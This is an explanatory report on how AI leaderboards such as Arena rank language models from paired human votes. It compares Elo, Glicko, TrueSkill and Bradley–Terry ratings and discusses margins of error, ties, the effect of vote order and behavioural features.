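# Elo-style ratings and behavioural data as ways to rank AI models

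## Paired comparisons, ratings and behavioural features

An AI leaderboard is a table that ranks AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Some leaderboards give every model the same test and count the correct answers. Others collect people's judgments about which of two models answered the same prompt better, then use many such judgments to calculate a rating for each model. The calculation comes from chess, where the physicist Arpad Elo devised a way to estimate players' strength from their results alone. The best-known leaderboard of this second kind belongs to Arena, the company behind arena.ai, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. In this report, lowercase "arena" means any leaderboard that works this way.

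Elo's system uses only whether a player won, lost or drew each game. A conversation with an AI model also produces behavioural data, including the length of the answers, the user's corrections and failed attempts to use a tool. Whether these data can improve a ranking depends on what information the votes already provide.

### One battle

A battle is one comparison in which a user votes on two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. The user types the prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out the site's method, that they offer no ready-made prompts because they want varied questions from real use. A user who cannot decide can keep talking to both models. The user can vote for either model, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names and draws new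 models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

Hiding the models' names stops voters from rewarding a favourite company. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, which excludes votes from the site's other mode, where users choose the two models themselves. A model's replies sometimes reveal its identity, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that named a model or its maker.

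Open-ended requests have no answer key, and Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the site, that it is hard to write a program to grade the answers. People can mark each answer out of ten, but one person's seven is another's nine. Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparisons because they could not hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading standard. A harsh marker and a generous one can cast the same vote on a pair, since each applies their own standard to both answers.

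However, a vote carries little information. A narrow preference and an overwhelming one both count as one win, and an answer can beat a poor one without being good.

### What a rating means

A rating is a number for each model, such that the difference between two numbers gives a predicted chance of winning. On the scale that chess and most AI leaderboards use, the rule is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1:

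P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If two models' ratings differ by 30 points, the exponent is −30/400, or −0.075, and 10 to that power is about 0.841. Dividing 1 by 1.841 gives 0.543, so the higher-rated model should win 54.3% of battles. A gap of 2 points gives 50.3%, close to a coin toss, while a gap of 400 points gives 90.9%, or odds of ten to one.

Elo-style predictions depend only on the gaps between models' scores. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave each prediction the same, so a score of 1,500 has no meaning by itself, and scores from different leaderboards can't be compared.

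Under this curve, odds also multiply across pairs. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at two to one, each gap is about 120 points, so A is rated about 240 points above C. The curve then predicts that A beats C at odds of four to one, or 80% of the time, even if the two have never met. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the statistics, that a list of n models has n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with its own true win chance, while ratings describe them all with n−1 free numbers. For the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard, that means 426 numbers instead of 90,951. This reduction makes a long leaderboard feasible, but it is valid only to the extent that people's preferences fit a single scale.

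### Why "Elo" scores are mostly Bradley–Terry scores

Elo's own method adjusts both players' ratings after every game. Chatbot Arena began by using this method in 2023, with nine models and about 4,700 votes. That December, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it would instead fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. In this statistical model, the log-odds of A beating B equal A's strength minus B's.

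Elo updates suit chess because players improve and decline, so recent games should count more, and because federations around the world need a calculation that anyone can do locally. Neither reason applies well to LMSYS, which had every vote in one place and whose models mostly did not change from week to week, although companies can alter the models they host without notice. The method that LMSYS adopted in place of Elo updates gave steadier ratings and better estimates of their uncertainty, and left the order of the models almost the same. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

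The old name remained in use. The table in that post is headed "Arena Elo Rating", and news reports still print "ELO" beside Arena's scores, although the company's FAQ names the method as Bradley–Terry and describes it only as similar to Elo. Arena's published leaderboard code also fits a Bradley–Terry model. The two methods calculate ratings differently, but they use the same curve, so the confusion does little harm to a reader of the table. Bradley–Terry strengths are on a natural-log scale, and multiplying them by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adding a constant converts them to Elo's scale. A difference in strength of 0.1 becomes a gap of about 17 points.

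### The Arena text leaderboard in late 2026

In early September 2026, the top three models on Arena scored 1507, 1505 and 1504. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly summary of Arena's tables, gives their margins of error as 5, 4 and 11 points. The third model's margin was wider because the model was new and had only 2,906 votes, compared with 27,189 for the first.

The official page dated 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026) has a different top five and ranks 427 models from 9,241,799 votes. The table below lists its top ten, with the margins and vote counts that IT之家 published beside the same scores on 30 November. The words in brackets after a model's name are settings for how much it reasons before answering. The last column applies the logistic curve to the score gap between each model and the leader.

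| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Leader's predicted chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
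| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

September's three leaders are now sixth, seventh and ninth because newer models entered the ranking above them. None of the three leaders' scores moved by more than three points.

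The top ten models are within 26 points of each other, so the first should beat the tenth in about 54 battles out of 100. Gaps further down are larger. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model, has a rating of 1305, and the curve gives the leader a 78% chance of beating it. The small model should still win more than one battle in five, presumably because both can handle plenty of everyday prompts.

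### Reliability and validity

A ranking is reliable if a new set of votes, gathered in the same way, would put the models in the same order, and valid if it measures what the reader cares about. A leaderboard can have either property without the other.

The margins in the table come from confidence intervals, which are ranges that allow for chance variation in the votes. The first and second models are 7 points apart. If the errors in their ratings are independent, the margin on that gap is the square root of 10² + 5², or about 11 points, so the second model could easily be the better one. The first and tenth models are 26 points apart with a similar margin, so more votes would be unlikely to reverse their order. That difference is still small, which is easy to miss in a table that shows only ranks.

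Chiang and colleagues proposed a ranking that accounts for margins of error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. On the rounded figures in the table, this rule puts the top four models joint first. The next five are joint third, because only the two leading Gemini models have intervals entirely above theirs, and Claude Opus 4.7 is fourth.

Small changes in score can change the ranking. On 23 November, IT之家's table for the previous week had Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth, both at 1503. A week later, Fable 5.2 had dropped one point and the two had switched places. The two tables share nearly all their votes, so an entirely new set of votes would probably change the order more.

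The number of votes needed to separate two models depends on the gap between their ratings. If each battle is modelled as a toss of a slightly biased coin, and the 95% margin of error must be no larger than the lead, a 30-point gap takes about 520 battles between the two models. A 2-point gap takes about 116,000, which is more than any model in the top ten has had against all its opponents. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires only a stabilised rating and at least 1,000 votes to list a model, which is enough to establish its approximate rank but hardly its exact one.

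Collecting more votes cannot establish that a rating is valid. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in a conference presentation of *Chatbot Arena*, name human satisfaction as the ultimate measure, and a vote between two answers measures that fairly directly, at least at the moment of voting. In their 2024 paper, they also found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is some evidence that the crowd does not vote at random. But a reader may instead need correct legal citations or working software, and the same week's tables show that rankings can differ by task. On Arena's web-development leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 stood first at 1822 and Gemini 4 Carbon fourth at 1769, a gap that gives Fable a 57.6% chance of winning a vote between them on the rating curve. On the text leaderboard, Carbon led Fable 5.2 by 25 points. The comparison is not perfectly clean because Fable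 ran at different reasoning settings on the two lists, but someone choosing between them to build websites would do badly to pick the one rated higher for everyday chat. IT之家 cautions alongside its tables that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

### Held-out prediction

A rating is a forecast of who wins, so researchers can check it against results. At the launch in 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates their ratings predicted with the actual ones and found that they matched relatively well. But they had computed the ratings from those same battles. A method with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce any past record, including its flukes, and still be useless for predicting the next battle.

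Held-out prediction avoids this by testing a rating on results that were not used to compute it. For example, one might fit the ratings on votes up to the end of October and then forecast November's battles. The two usual scores for the forecasts are accuracy, which is the share of battles the favourite won, and log loss, which also takes into account how confident the forecasts were. Log loss is the average, over all battles, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. A lower log loss is better, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.693.

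Suppose A meets B in four held-out battles and wins three. One rating system gave A a 60% chance of winning each battle, and another gave it 95%. Both predicted that A would win every time, so both have an accuracy of 75%. The first system's log loss is 0.511 for each battle A won and 0.916 for the one it lost, an average of 0.612. The second system's is 0.051 for each battle A won but 2.996 for the one it lost. Its average is 0.787, which is worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by giving A a 50% chance each time. Chiang and colleagues fit their ratings by minimising this same quantity, which they call binary cross-entropy, over the votes they have. The held-out version is calculated on votes that were not used in the fit.

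Even a perfect forecaster scores poorly when models are closely matched. If model A has a 54.3% chance of beating model B, the best possible long-run accuracy is 54.3% and the best log loss is about 0.689, slightly below the 0.693 of a coin flip. Low accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a rating is bad. Claiming that one method predicts better than another requires testing both on the same held-out battles.

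A fair comparison between ratings and behavioural methods also requires that both use the same information. For each new comparison, a rating system's only input is which two models are competing. Predicting the vote is easier for a system that also uses the two finished answers, and easier still for one that uses the user's next message, which may be a complaint. Such systems may be useful, but predicting votes better with this extra information does not show that they estimate the models' quality better than a rating does.

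### What behavioural features can do

A behavioural feature is a measured property of an interaction other than its result, such as answer length, tool errors or user corrections. A leaderboard can use such features to predict results, to correct votes or to replace them.

A feature can be used to predict which model will win, and the natural test is how well it does on held-out comparisons. The most developed case in AI is the reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses. Fang and colleagues describe how it fits into the Bradley–Terry framework. An ordinary rating gives each AI model one fixed strength, whereas a reward model computes a strength from the prompt and the response. The difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. A reward model can therefore predict preferences for prompts and responses that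 were not in its training data.

A correction still measures votes but is meant to remove the influence of a feature that should not count. It adds a term to the fit, so the log-odds of A beating B equal the difference in strength plus a coefficient times the difference in that feature. The ratings then describe battles in which both sides are equal on the feature.

In May 2026, Arena added terms for two voting biases, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It had been turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles part-way through, and voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model they had been talking to. If a site assigns sides at random, the bias towards the left largely cancels out over many battles, but the bias towards the same organisation does not, because it most often helps the companies whose models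 people already use.

Hardly anyone thinks a model should be rated higher because its answer appeared on the left. It is harder to decide whether to correct for answer length, since a longer answer may be padded or more complete, and a correction that removes the effect of padding can also remove some of the credit for completeness. Testing predictions on held-out votes can't settle whether length should count. A length term may well improve those predictions, but that would show only that length influences voters.

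A leaderboard can rank models directly by behavioural features instead of votes. Arena has done this since June 2026 on a leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), using signals such as file downloads and retries. How well the features predict votes is no longer the right test, because the leaderboard isn't trying to match votes. A low number of retries may mean that the model got things right the first time or that its users gave up, and someone has to check what happened to the work to find out which.

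## How Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and Bradley–Terry estimate skill

Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and the Bradley–Terry model each estimate a competitor's strength as one number, from results alone. Their predictions depend on the difference between two competitors' numbers. How a competitor won has no effect, so a chess win in 20 moves counts the same as one in 80.

The systems differ in whether they let strength change over time and whether they track the uncertainty of each estimate. These differences come from the problems their designers were trying to solve, and they matter when the competitors are AI models instead of chess players.

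### Elo

Elo's method compares the result of each game with the result that the players' ratings predicted. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the prediction is an expected score between 0 and 1. For player A against player B, this score, E_A, is the value of the logistic curve at the rating gap R_A − R_B. After the game, A's rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

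Here S_A is A's actual score, and the constant K caps the change from one game. If both players have the same K, B loses what A gains.

Suppose A has a rating of 1600, B has 1500, and K is 20. A's expected score is 0.64, so A gains 7.2 points for a win and drops 12.8 for a loss. If A wins 64% of such games, the gains and losses cancel on average and the rating stays near 1600. If A wins more often, the rating rises until the expected score matches the results.

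Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game in a bell curve centred on the player's skill, with the same spread for everyone. Most current versions of his system use a logistic curve instead because its advocates argue that it fits chess results better, as Herbrich, Minka and Graepel note in *TrueSkill*, the paper that introduced Microsoft's rating system.

A large K lets a rating keep up with a fast-improving player, but it also lets the rating jump after a lucky win. FIDE, the World Chess Federation, uses a K of 40 for a new player's first 30 games, then 20, and then 10 once the player's rating reaches 2400, according to *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues, 2020). The tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) shows that Arena's early code used a K of only 4.

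With a constant K, a rating never settles completely. If a model of fixed strength keeps playing equally strong opponents whose ratings are correct, its rating keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of roughly √(87K) points, which is 19 points for K = 4 and 59 points for K = 40. Even if the model hasn't changed, the influence of any one battle halves after about 120 more battles when K = 4 and after about 12 when K = 40.

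Users of Elo usually take K and the curve's constant of 400 from convention, but they can check both against results. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve schedules for K on 4.6 million online games of Ludo. The schedules predicted winners about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.548 and 0.554. A constant of about 500 fitted the results better than 400, which means that a given rating gap favoured the higher-rated player less than Elo's usual formula implies. Ludo involves dice and the online game was newly released, so these numbers may not carry over to other contests.

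### Glicko

Under Elo, a rating of 1500 from three games looks the same as a rating of 1500 from three thousand. The statistician Mark Glickman calls this the "fundamental weakness" of Elo-based systems in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000). His Glicko system, which dates from the mid-1990s, gives each player a second number, the rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of the estimate. A player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50 probably has a true strength between about 1400 and 1600. New players usually start with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350.

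Glicko processes games in batches called rating periods, such as a month. Glickman sets out the formulas in *Glicko-Boost*, a description of a later extension. Leaving out the extension's allowance for playing white, a player with rating r and deviation RD who meets opponents j = 1, 2, … and scores s_j against them gets these updates:

q = ln 10 / 400

g(RD_j) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD_j²/π²)

E_j = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(RD_j)(r − r_j)/400))

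1/d² = q² Σ g(RD_j)² E_j(1 − E_j)

RD′ = 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²)

r′ = r + q RD′² Σ g(RD_j)(s_j − E_j)

The last line is Elo's update with a K that adjusts automatically. The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of a game against an opponent whose rating is uncertain. The quantity 1/d² measures how much information the period's games provide about the player. It is largest for even matches, where E_j(1 − E_j) reaches its maximum of 0.25. This information is added to what was already known about the player, so RD shrinks with every game.

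Suppose two players rated 1500 each beat an established opponent who is also rated 1500 and has an RD of 50. The first player is new, with an RD of 350, so their rating rises by 175 points and their RD falls to 248. The second player already has an RD of 50, so their rating rises by 7 points and their RD barely changes. If the second player had beaten a newcomer instead, they would have gained 5 points, because a win over an unknown opponent is weaker evidence of skill.

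RD also grows between periods, because a player's skill may have changed unobserved:

RD_new = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350

In Glicko, the constant c sets how quickly uncertainty about a player's rating grows over time. If c is 34.6 and a player with a rating deviation (RD) of 50 stops playing, their RD rises to 350, the value for a new player, after 100 rating periods.

Dehpanah and colleagues point out that a very active player's RD can become so small that the rating hardly moves even while the player improves. Glicko-2 adds a volatility for each player, which rises after results that don't fit the rating, so a sudden change in skill leads to larger updates. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001) develops the underlying statistical model, in which the rate at which skill changes varies at random.

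### TrueSkill

Elo and Glicko cover contests between two players. Microsoft needed ratings for Xbox Live, its online gaming service, where eight people might play against each other or in two teams of four. Such a match produces an order of finish, often of teams, but Microsoft needed a rating for each person to arrange the next match.

Herbrich and colleagues model this in two layers. Player i's skill is an unknown quantity with a bell-shaped distribution of mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, which plays the same part as Glicko's RD. In each match the player produces a performance, scattered around that skill with a fixed standard deviation β. The higher performance wins. For two players and no draws, the chance that i beats j is

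P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/c), where c² = 2β² + σ_i² + σ_j²

and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If i wins, the updates are

t = (μ_i − μ_j)/c, v = φ(t)/Φ(t), w = v(v + t)

μ_i′ = μ_i + (σ_i²/c)v and μ_j′ = μ_j − (σ_j²/c)v

σ² → σ²(1 − (σ²/c²)w), for each player

where φ is the height of the bell curve at t. An upset makes t negative and v large, so both ratings move a long way. When a clear favourite wins, v is close to zero and little happens.

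On Microsoft's scale, new players start with μ = 25, σ = 8.33 and β = 4.17. After one game between two newcomers, the winner has a μ of 29.2, the loser has 20.8, and both have a σ of 7.2. The site displays μ − 3σ, which starts at 0 for everyone and is 7.6 for the winner after this game. Players therefore reach the top of the table only once they have won a lot and played enough to make the estimate fairly certain. To allow for changes in skill, the system adds a small fixed amount to σ² before each match.

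TrueSkill treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, and teams finish in the order of their totals. The exact distribution of each player's skill after a team match is hard to calculate, so the algorithm approximates it with a new bell curve, using the result to update first the teams and then their members. An eight-player match contains 28 pairwise results, which makes learning fast. Herbrich and colleagues found that the ratings of two of the highest-rated players converged after about ten eight-player games.

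The researchers compared TrueSkill with Elo on matches from the test version of *Halo 2*, a shooting game. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. In a harder test, each system selected the fifth of the games it rated most evenly matched, and the other system predicted the winners. Elo got 40.6% of TrueSkill's one-against-one selection wrong, while TrueSkill got only 30.8% of Elo's wrong, so TrueSkill was considerably better at recognising a close match. In small-team games, TrueSkill's overall error rate was slightly higher than Elo's. Most of those games were capture-the-flag, and the researchers suggest that adding up individual performances may describe that kind of teamwork badly.

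TrueSkill still uses only who played and who finished where. Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Team-based Battle Royale Games* that it ignores how players interact, a limitation Microsoft addressed in TrueSkill 2.

### Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model is older than the other three. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. It gives each competitor a fixed strength u, and the chance of winning is the logistic function of the difference:

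P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)))

This is Elo's curve on a different scale. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the entire record of results most probable. For any proposed set of strengths, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of everything that happened:

L(u) = Π P(winner beats loser), over all battles

Maximising this product is equivalent to minimising log loss on the same battles.

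The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes one row of data with a column for every model, containing +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the first model won. The fitted coefficients are the strengths. Because only differences between strengths affect the predictions, the analyst has to choose a zero point, for example by setting one model's strength to zero or making the strengths sum to zero.

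At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the ratings depend only on each model's total wins and how often it met each opponent. Fang and colleagues give another reason to treat Bradley–Terry as a default. Among all sets of pairwise probabilities with the same average scores, Bradley–Terry's have the highest entropy, which roughly means that they build in the least extra structure.

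If a model has won every battle, its strength has no finite best estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as the strength increases. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds a penalty on large strengths, which helps to produce a unique answer when there are few battles. The paper, by members of the Arena team, also shows that running the Bradley–Terry regression online, with a single corrective step after each battle, gives Elo's update, where K is the size of the step.

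The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to contests among more than two competitors. It assigns first place at random, with each competitor's probability proportional to e^u, then assigns second place the same way among those left, and so on. If A, B and C have values of e^u in the ratio 4:2:1, the chance that they finish in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%.

A single fit also makes it possible to calculate confidence intervals. One method, the bootstrap, draws battles at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, and then refits the ratings. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ratings forms its interval. A closed-form calculation is faster. It uses how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, since a flat peak means a wide range of ratings would explain the results about equally well.

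### Six battles under three systems

Suppose three new models, A, B and C, play six battles in this order: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. Each pair meets twice, and A finishes with three wins, B with two and C with one.

For Elo, let all three start at 1500 with a K of 40. The first battle is between equals, so A gains 20 points and B loses 20. By the third battle A leads C by 41 points, and C's win earns 22. Glicko starts all three at 1500 with an RD of 350 and treats the six battles as one rating period. For Bradley–Terry, let x be the odds that A beats B. The record is symmetrical, so x is also the odds that B beats C, and the odds that A beats C are x². A's predicted wins must add up to three:

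2x/(1 + x) + 2x²/(1 + x²) = 3

The solution is x = 2.13, or 131 points on Elo's scale. The table centres those ratings on 1500 for comparison.

| | Elo (K = 40) | Glicko | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1536 | 1667 (RD 209) | 1631 |
| B | 1502 | 1500 (RD 209) | 1500 |
| C | 1462 | 1333 (RD 209) | 1369 |
| Predicted chance that A beats C | 60% | 80% | 82% |

All three systems produce the same order but very different gaps. Elo's ratings have had little time to move apart, and with Arena's K of 4 they would be about 1504, 1500 and 1496. Glicko makes large changes because it starts from large deviations. It also exaggerates them a little, because it rates A and C against each other's old ratings and so doesn't account for C having turned out to be weak. Glicko-Boost repeats the update with the opponents' new ratings, and in Glickman's worked example this second pass makes every change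 smaller. For the six battles here, it would bring A down to about 1601 and C up to about 1399.

A and C each won one of their two battles, yet Bradley–Terry gives A an 82% chance of beating C. A's advantage comes from the results against B, which lost twice to A and beat C twice. Such indirect evidence is useful when many pairs have never met, but it depends on strengths lying on a single scale.

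The order of the battles affects only Elo in this example. If C's win came last instead of third, Elo would put A at 1529 and C at 1469, which would narrow the gap between them from 73 points to 60. Bradley–Terry's ratings would stay the same, and so would Glicko's if all six battles remained in one period.

None of these numbers is very reliable after only six battles. The usual 95% interval for Bradley–Terry's 263-point gap between A and C is plus or minus 475 points, which easily includes the possibility that C is better. Glicko's deviations also show high uncertainty, but Elo's table includes no measure of uncertainty.

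### Fixed and changing strength

| System | Lets strength change? | Tracks uncertainty? | Processes results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Yes, by giving recent games more weight | No | After each game |
| Glicko | Yes, RD grows between periods | Yes | After each rating period |
| TrueSkill | Yes, σ grows before each match | Yes | After each match |
| Bradley–Terry | No | Through intervals calculated from the fit | All at once |

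Letting old results fade suits chess players but not most released AI models. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same, so a battle from its first day is as informative as one from yesterday. A running update discards most of that information. In the earlier example of a model that meets equal opponents, an Elo rating with a K of 4 is about as precise as a Bradley–Terry fit on 350 battles, even if the model has played 50,000. The top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard span only 26 points, so a random error of 19 points would make their order close to meaningless.

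LMSYS saw Arena's early Elo ratings vary considerably and tried to find a K that kept them steady while letting new models rise quickly. It settled on shuffling the battles into 1,000 random orders, running Elo on each, and combining the scores, which produced stable ratings. But LMSYS also based its confidence intervals on the spread across those runs, and they were too wide because they measured the uncertainty of a single Elo run. The switch to Bradley–Terry in December 2023 removed the dependence on order and gave intervals that reflected the number of votes.

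The argument for a single fit fails if the model behind a name changes, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4. Arena had pooled the votes for all versions under one name, but on 27 June 2023 the service that supplied the model switched automatically from the March version to the June version. When LMSYS separated the two, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. That 49-point gap means the March version should win 57% of battles between them, so a pooled rating would have been wrong for both. GPT-3.5 Turbo went through a similar change, but its rating hardly moved (1106 before, 1112 after).

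The GPT-4 gap might also have arisen because Arena's users or their prompts changed around July, or because the March version had never been compared with models added after its removal. LMSYS brought the March version back, and its win rates held up after 1,000 new votes. This counts against both explanations, because the new votes came from current users and included battles with newer models.

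Giving each version its own name accounts for changes in the models but not in the voters. If users start to bring harder programming questions or tire of a chatty style, old and new votes measure somewhat different things, and a Bradley–Terry fit averages over them. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, an online score adapts to such changes but never converges. It adapts only for models that are still being compared, so a retired model would keep a rating from voters with different tastes. Fitting Bradley–Terry only to recent votes would treat current models equally but leave fewer votes for each one. Fang and colleagues describe another option, which lets each model's strength vary over time, as u_i(t), within the fit. This requires enough battles at each stage to estimate the changes.

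### Arena-Rank

Arena, then called LMArena, released its current ranking code as an open-source Python package, Arena-Rank. The package replaced code that Arena had stopped maintaining after it split from LMSYS. It is more than 30 times as fast as the old version because it calculates confidence intervals in closed form instead of by bootstrap and uses faster optimisation software. It also includes reweighting for models with fewer battles and an extension for the terms that correct for style.

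The company's minimal example downloads a public set of Arena battles and calculates ratings from only three columns: the first model's name, the second model's name, and the winner. It does not use the prompts or answers. The same code can rank basketball teams or players of the video game *Super Smash Bros.*, and the package includes examples of both.

Publishing the code lets outsiders check how Arena calculates ratings from votes, at least for the battles Arena also publishes. The package does not cover how Arena collects and prepares the data, because Arena deliberately separated that work from the leaderboard calculation.

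### Ties

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20.4% of the roughly 1.37 million battles among 129 models that Arena had collected by September 2024 ended in ties. The basic Bradley–Terry model allows only a win or a loss. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which is easy to do and pulls the ratings of two models that often tie closer together. But the model still assigns ties a probability of zero, so it cannot predict how often they will occur.

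Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. Both use π = e^u for strength and add one parameter, ν, which sets how common ties are. In Rao and Kupper's model of 1967, a judge can't tell the competitors apart if the perceived difference falls below a threshold:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + νπ_j)

The probability that neither wins is the chance of a tie. TrueSkill handles draws in much the same way, with a margin that one performance must exceed to count as a win. Davidson's model of 1970 instead treats a tie as a third option with a strength of its own:

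P(tie) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

If two equal models tie 20% of the time, ν is 1.5 in Rao and Kupper's model and 0.5 in Davidson's. For two models 400 points apart, Rao and Kupper's model then predicts ties in 6.8% of battles and Davidson's in 12.6%. Davidson's model also keeps the odds among decided battles at exactly ten to one, whereas Rao and Kupper's raises them to about fourteen to one.

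In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows, and the gap is the only thing that distinguishes one pair from another. Ameli and colleagues found that this was too simple for Arena's data, with errors of more than 10% on ties. Two models might tie often because they give near-identical answers, while two others of equal strength have such different styles that voters nearly always prefer one. A separate threshold for every pair would solve this but would need 3,455 extra parameters, one for each pair that had met, and would risk fitting noise. The researchers instead gave each model a short list of tie parameters and built the threshold for a pair from the two models' lists:

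η_ij = g_i·φ_j + g_j·φ_i

Here η_ij is the logarithm of ν for models i and j, g_i is the list of numbers estimated for model i, and φ_i is a list of numbers fixed in advance. This "factored" model reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a comparable amount. Both figures measure the fit to recorded battles, which extra parameters nearly always improve.

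The effect on the leaderboard was much smaller. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 versions of these models and found them highly correlated. The top chatbots' places were stable, and most changes were lower down the list. Whether a version allowed the performances of different chatbots to vary together affected the order more than how it handled ties. Counting a tie as half a win is therefore reasonable for ranking the leading chatbots, but poor for predicting how often a user will see no difference between two of them.

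## Whether the same votes always give the same ranking

A ranking method is stable if the same votes always produce the same ranking. Neither the order of the votes nor the analyst's choice of settings should change which model comes first. Stability is a weaker requirement than reliability, which concerns whether a new set of votes would give a similar ranking. A stable method can still put two models in the wrong order every time it is run on the same votes, if those votes are unrepresentative by chance.

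The same votes can produce different Elo rankings if they are processed in a different order. Suppose models A and B both start at 1500, with a K of 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. A is now the slight favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so B gains 17.5 points when it wins the second battle. B finishes at 1501.5 and A at 1498.5, a lead of about 3 points that B has only because it won last.

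Streaks make the effect larger. If A wins five battles in a row and B wins the next five, B ends about 50 points ahead, with a predicted 57% chance of winning the next battle. The reverse order would put A 50 points ahead. With a K of 4, the lead would be only 1 point. A Bradley–Terry fit rates the two models equally in all these cases because it uses only each model's total wins against the other.

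### Shuffled votes

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, ran the first systematic test of how much the order of votes matters for language models. They simulated 1,000 battles between two models, giving model A a fixed chance of winning each one. They then shuffled the results into new orders and ran Elo on each, starting both models at 1400. Every shuffle contains the same wins and losses, so any difference in the final ratings comes from the order alone.

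When model A's chance of winning was 60% or more, the ratings were stable. When it was close to 50%, the two models' ratings kept crossing within a single ordering of the votes, so the leader depended on where the sequence stopped. Averaging over many orderings removed most of this instability. The averages levelled off after about 100 orderings, and at a 55% chance of winning, A's average rating was consistently higher.

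Boubdir and colleagues found the same pattern in human votes from Chatbot Arena. They left out ties and chose pairs of models with at least 300 remaining comparisons. Claude 1 had won 59% of its battles against Claude 2.1, and its lead held across different values of K and numbers of orderings of the votes. The March version of GPT-4 had won only 51% against the June version. Its ratings were volatile under a single ordering and steadier when averaged over 100 or 10,000 orderings, especially with a low K. The researchers therefore advise averaging over at least 100 orderings.

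This averaging removes only the noise that the order adds. If A's true chance of winning is 51%, B will still win more than half of 1,000 battles about one time in four, and reshuffling those votes can't then show that A is better. The error bars in *Elo Uncovered* also reflect only the noise from the order, because they give the standard error of the average across shuffles. They shrink as the analyst adds shuffles, even if nobody casts another vote.

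### The choice of K

A larger K corrects a wrong rating faster but makes ratings less steady. Suppose a new model enters 200 points below its true strength and meets opponents rated at its starting level. It needs about 140 battles to make up half the difference with a K of 4, and about 17 with a K of 32. But the larger K leaves a random error of about 53 points in the long run, compared with 19 for the smaller one.

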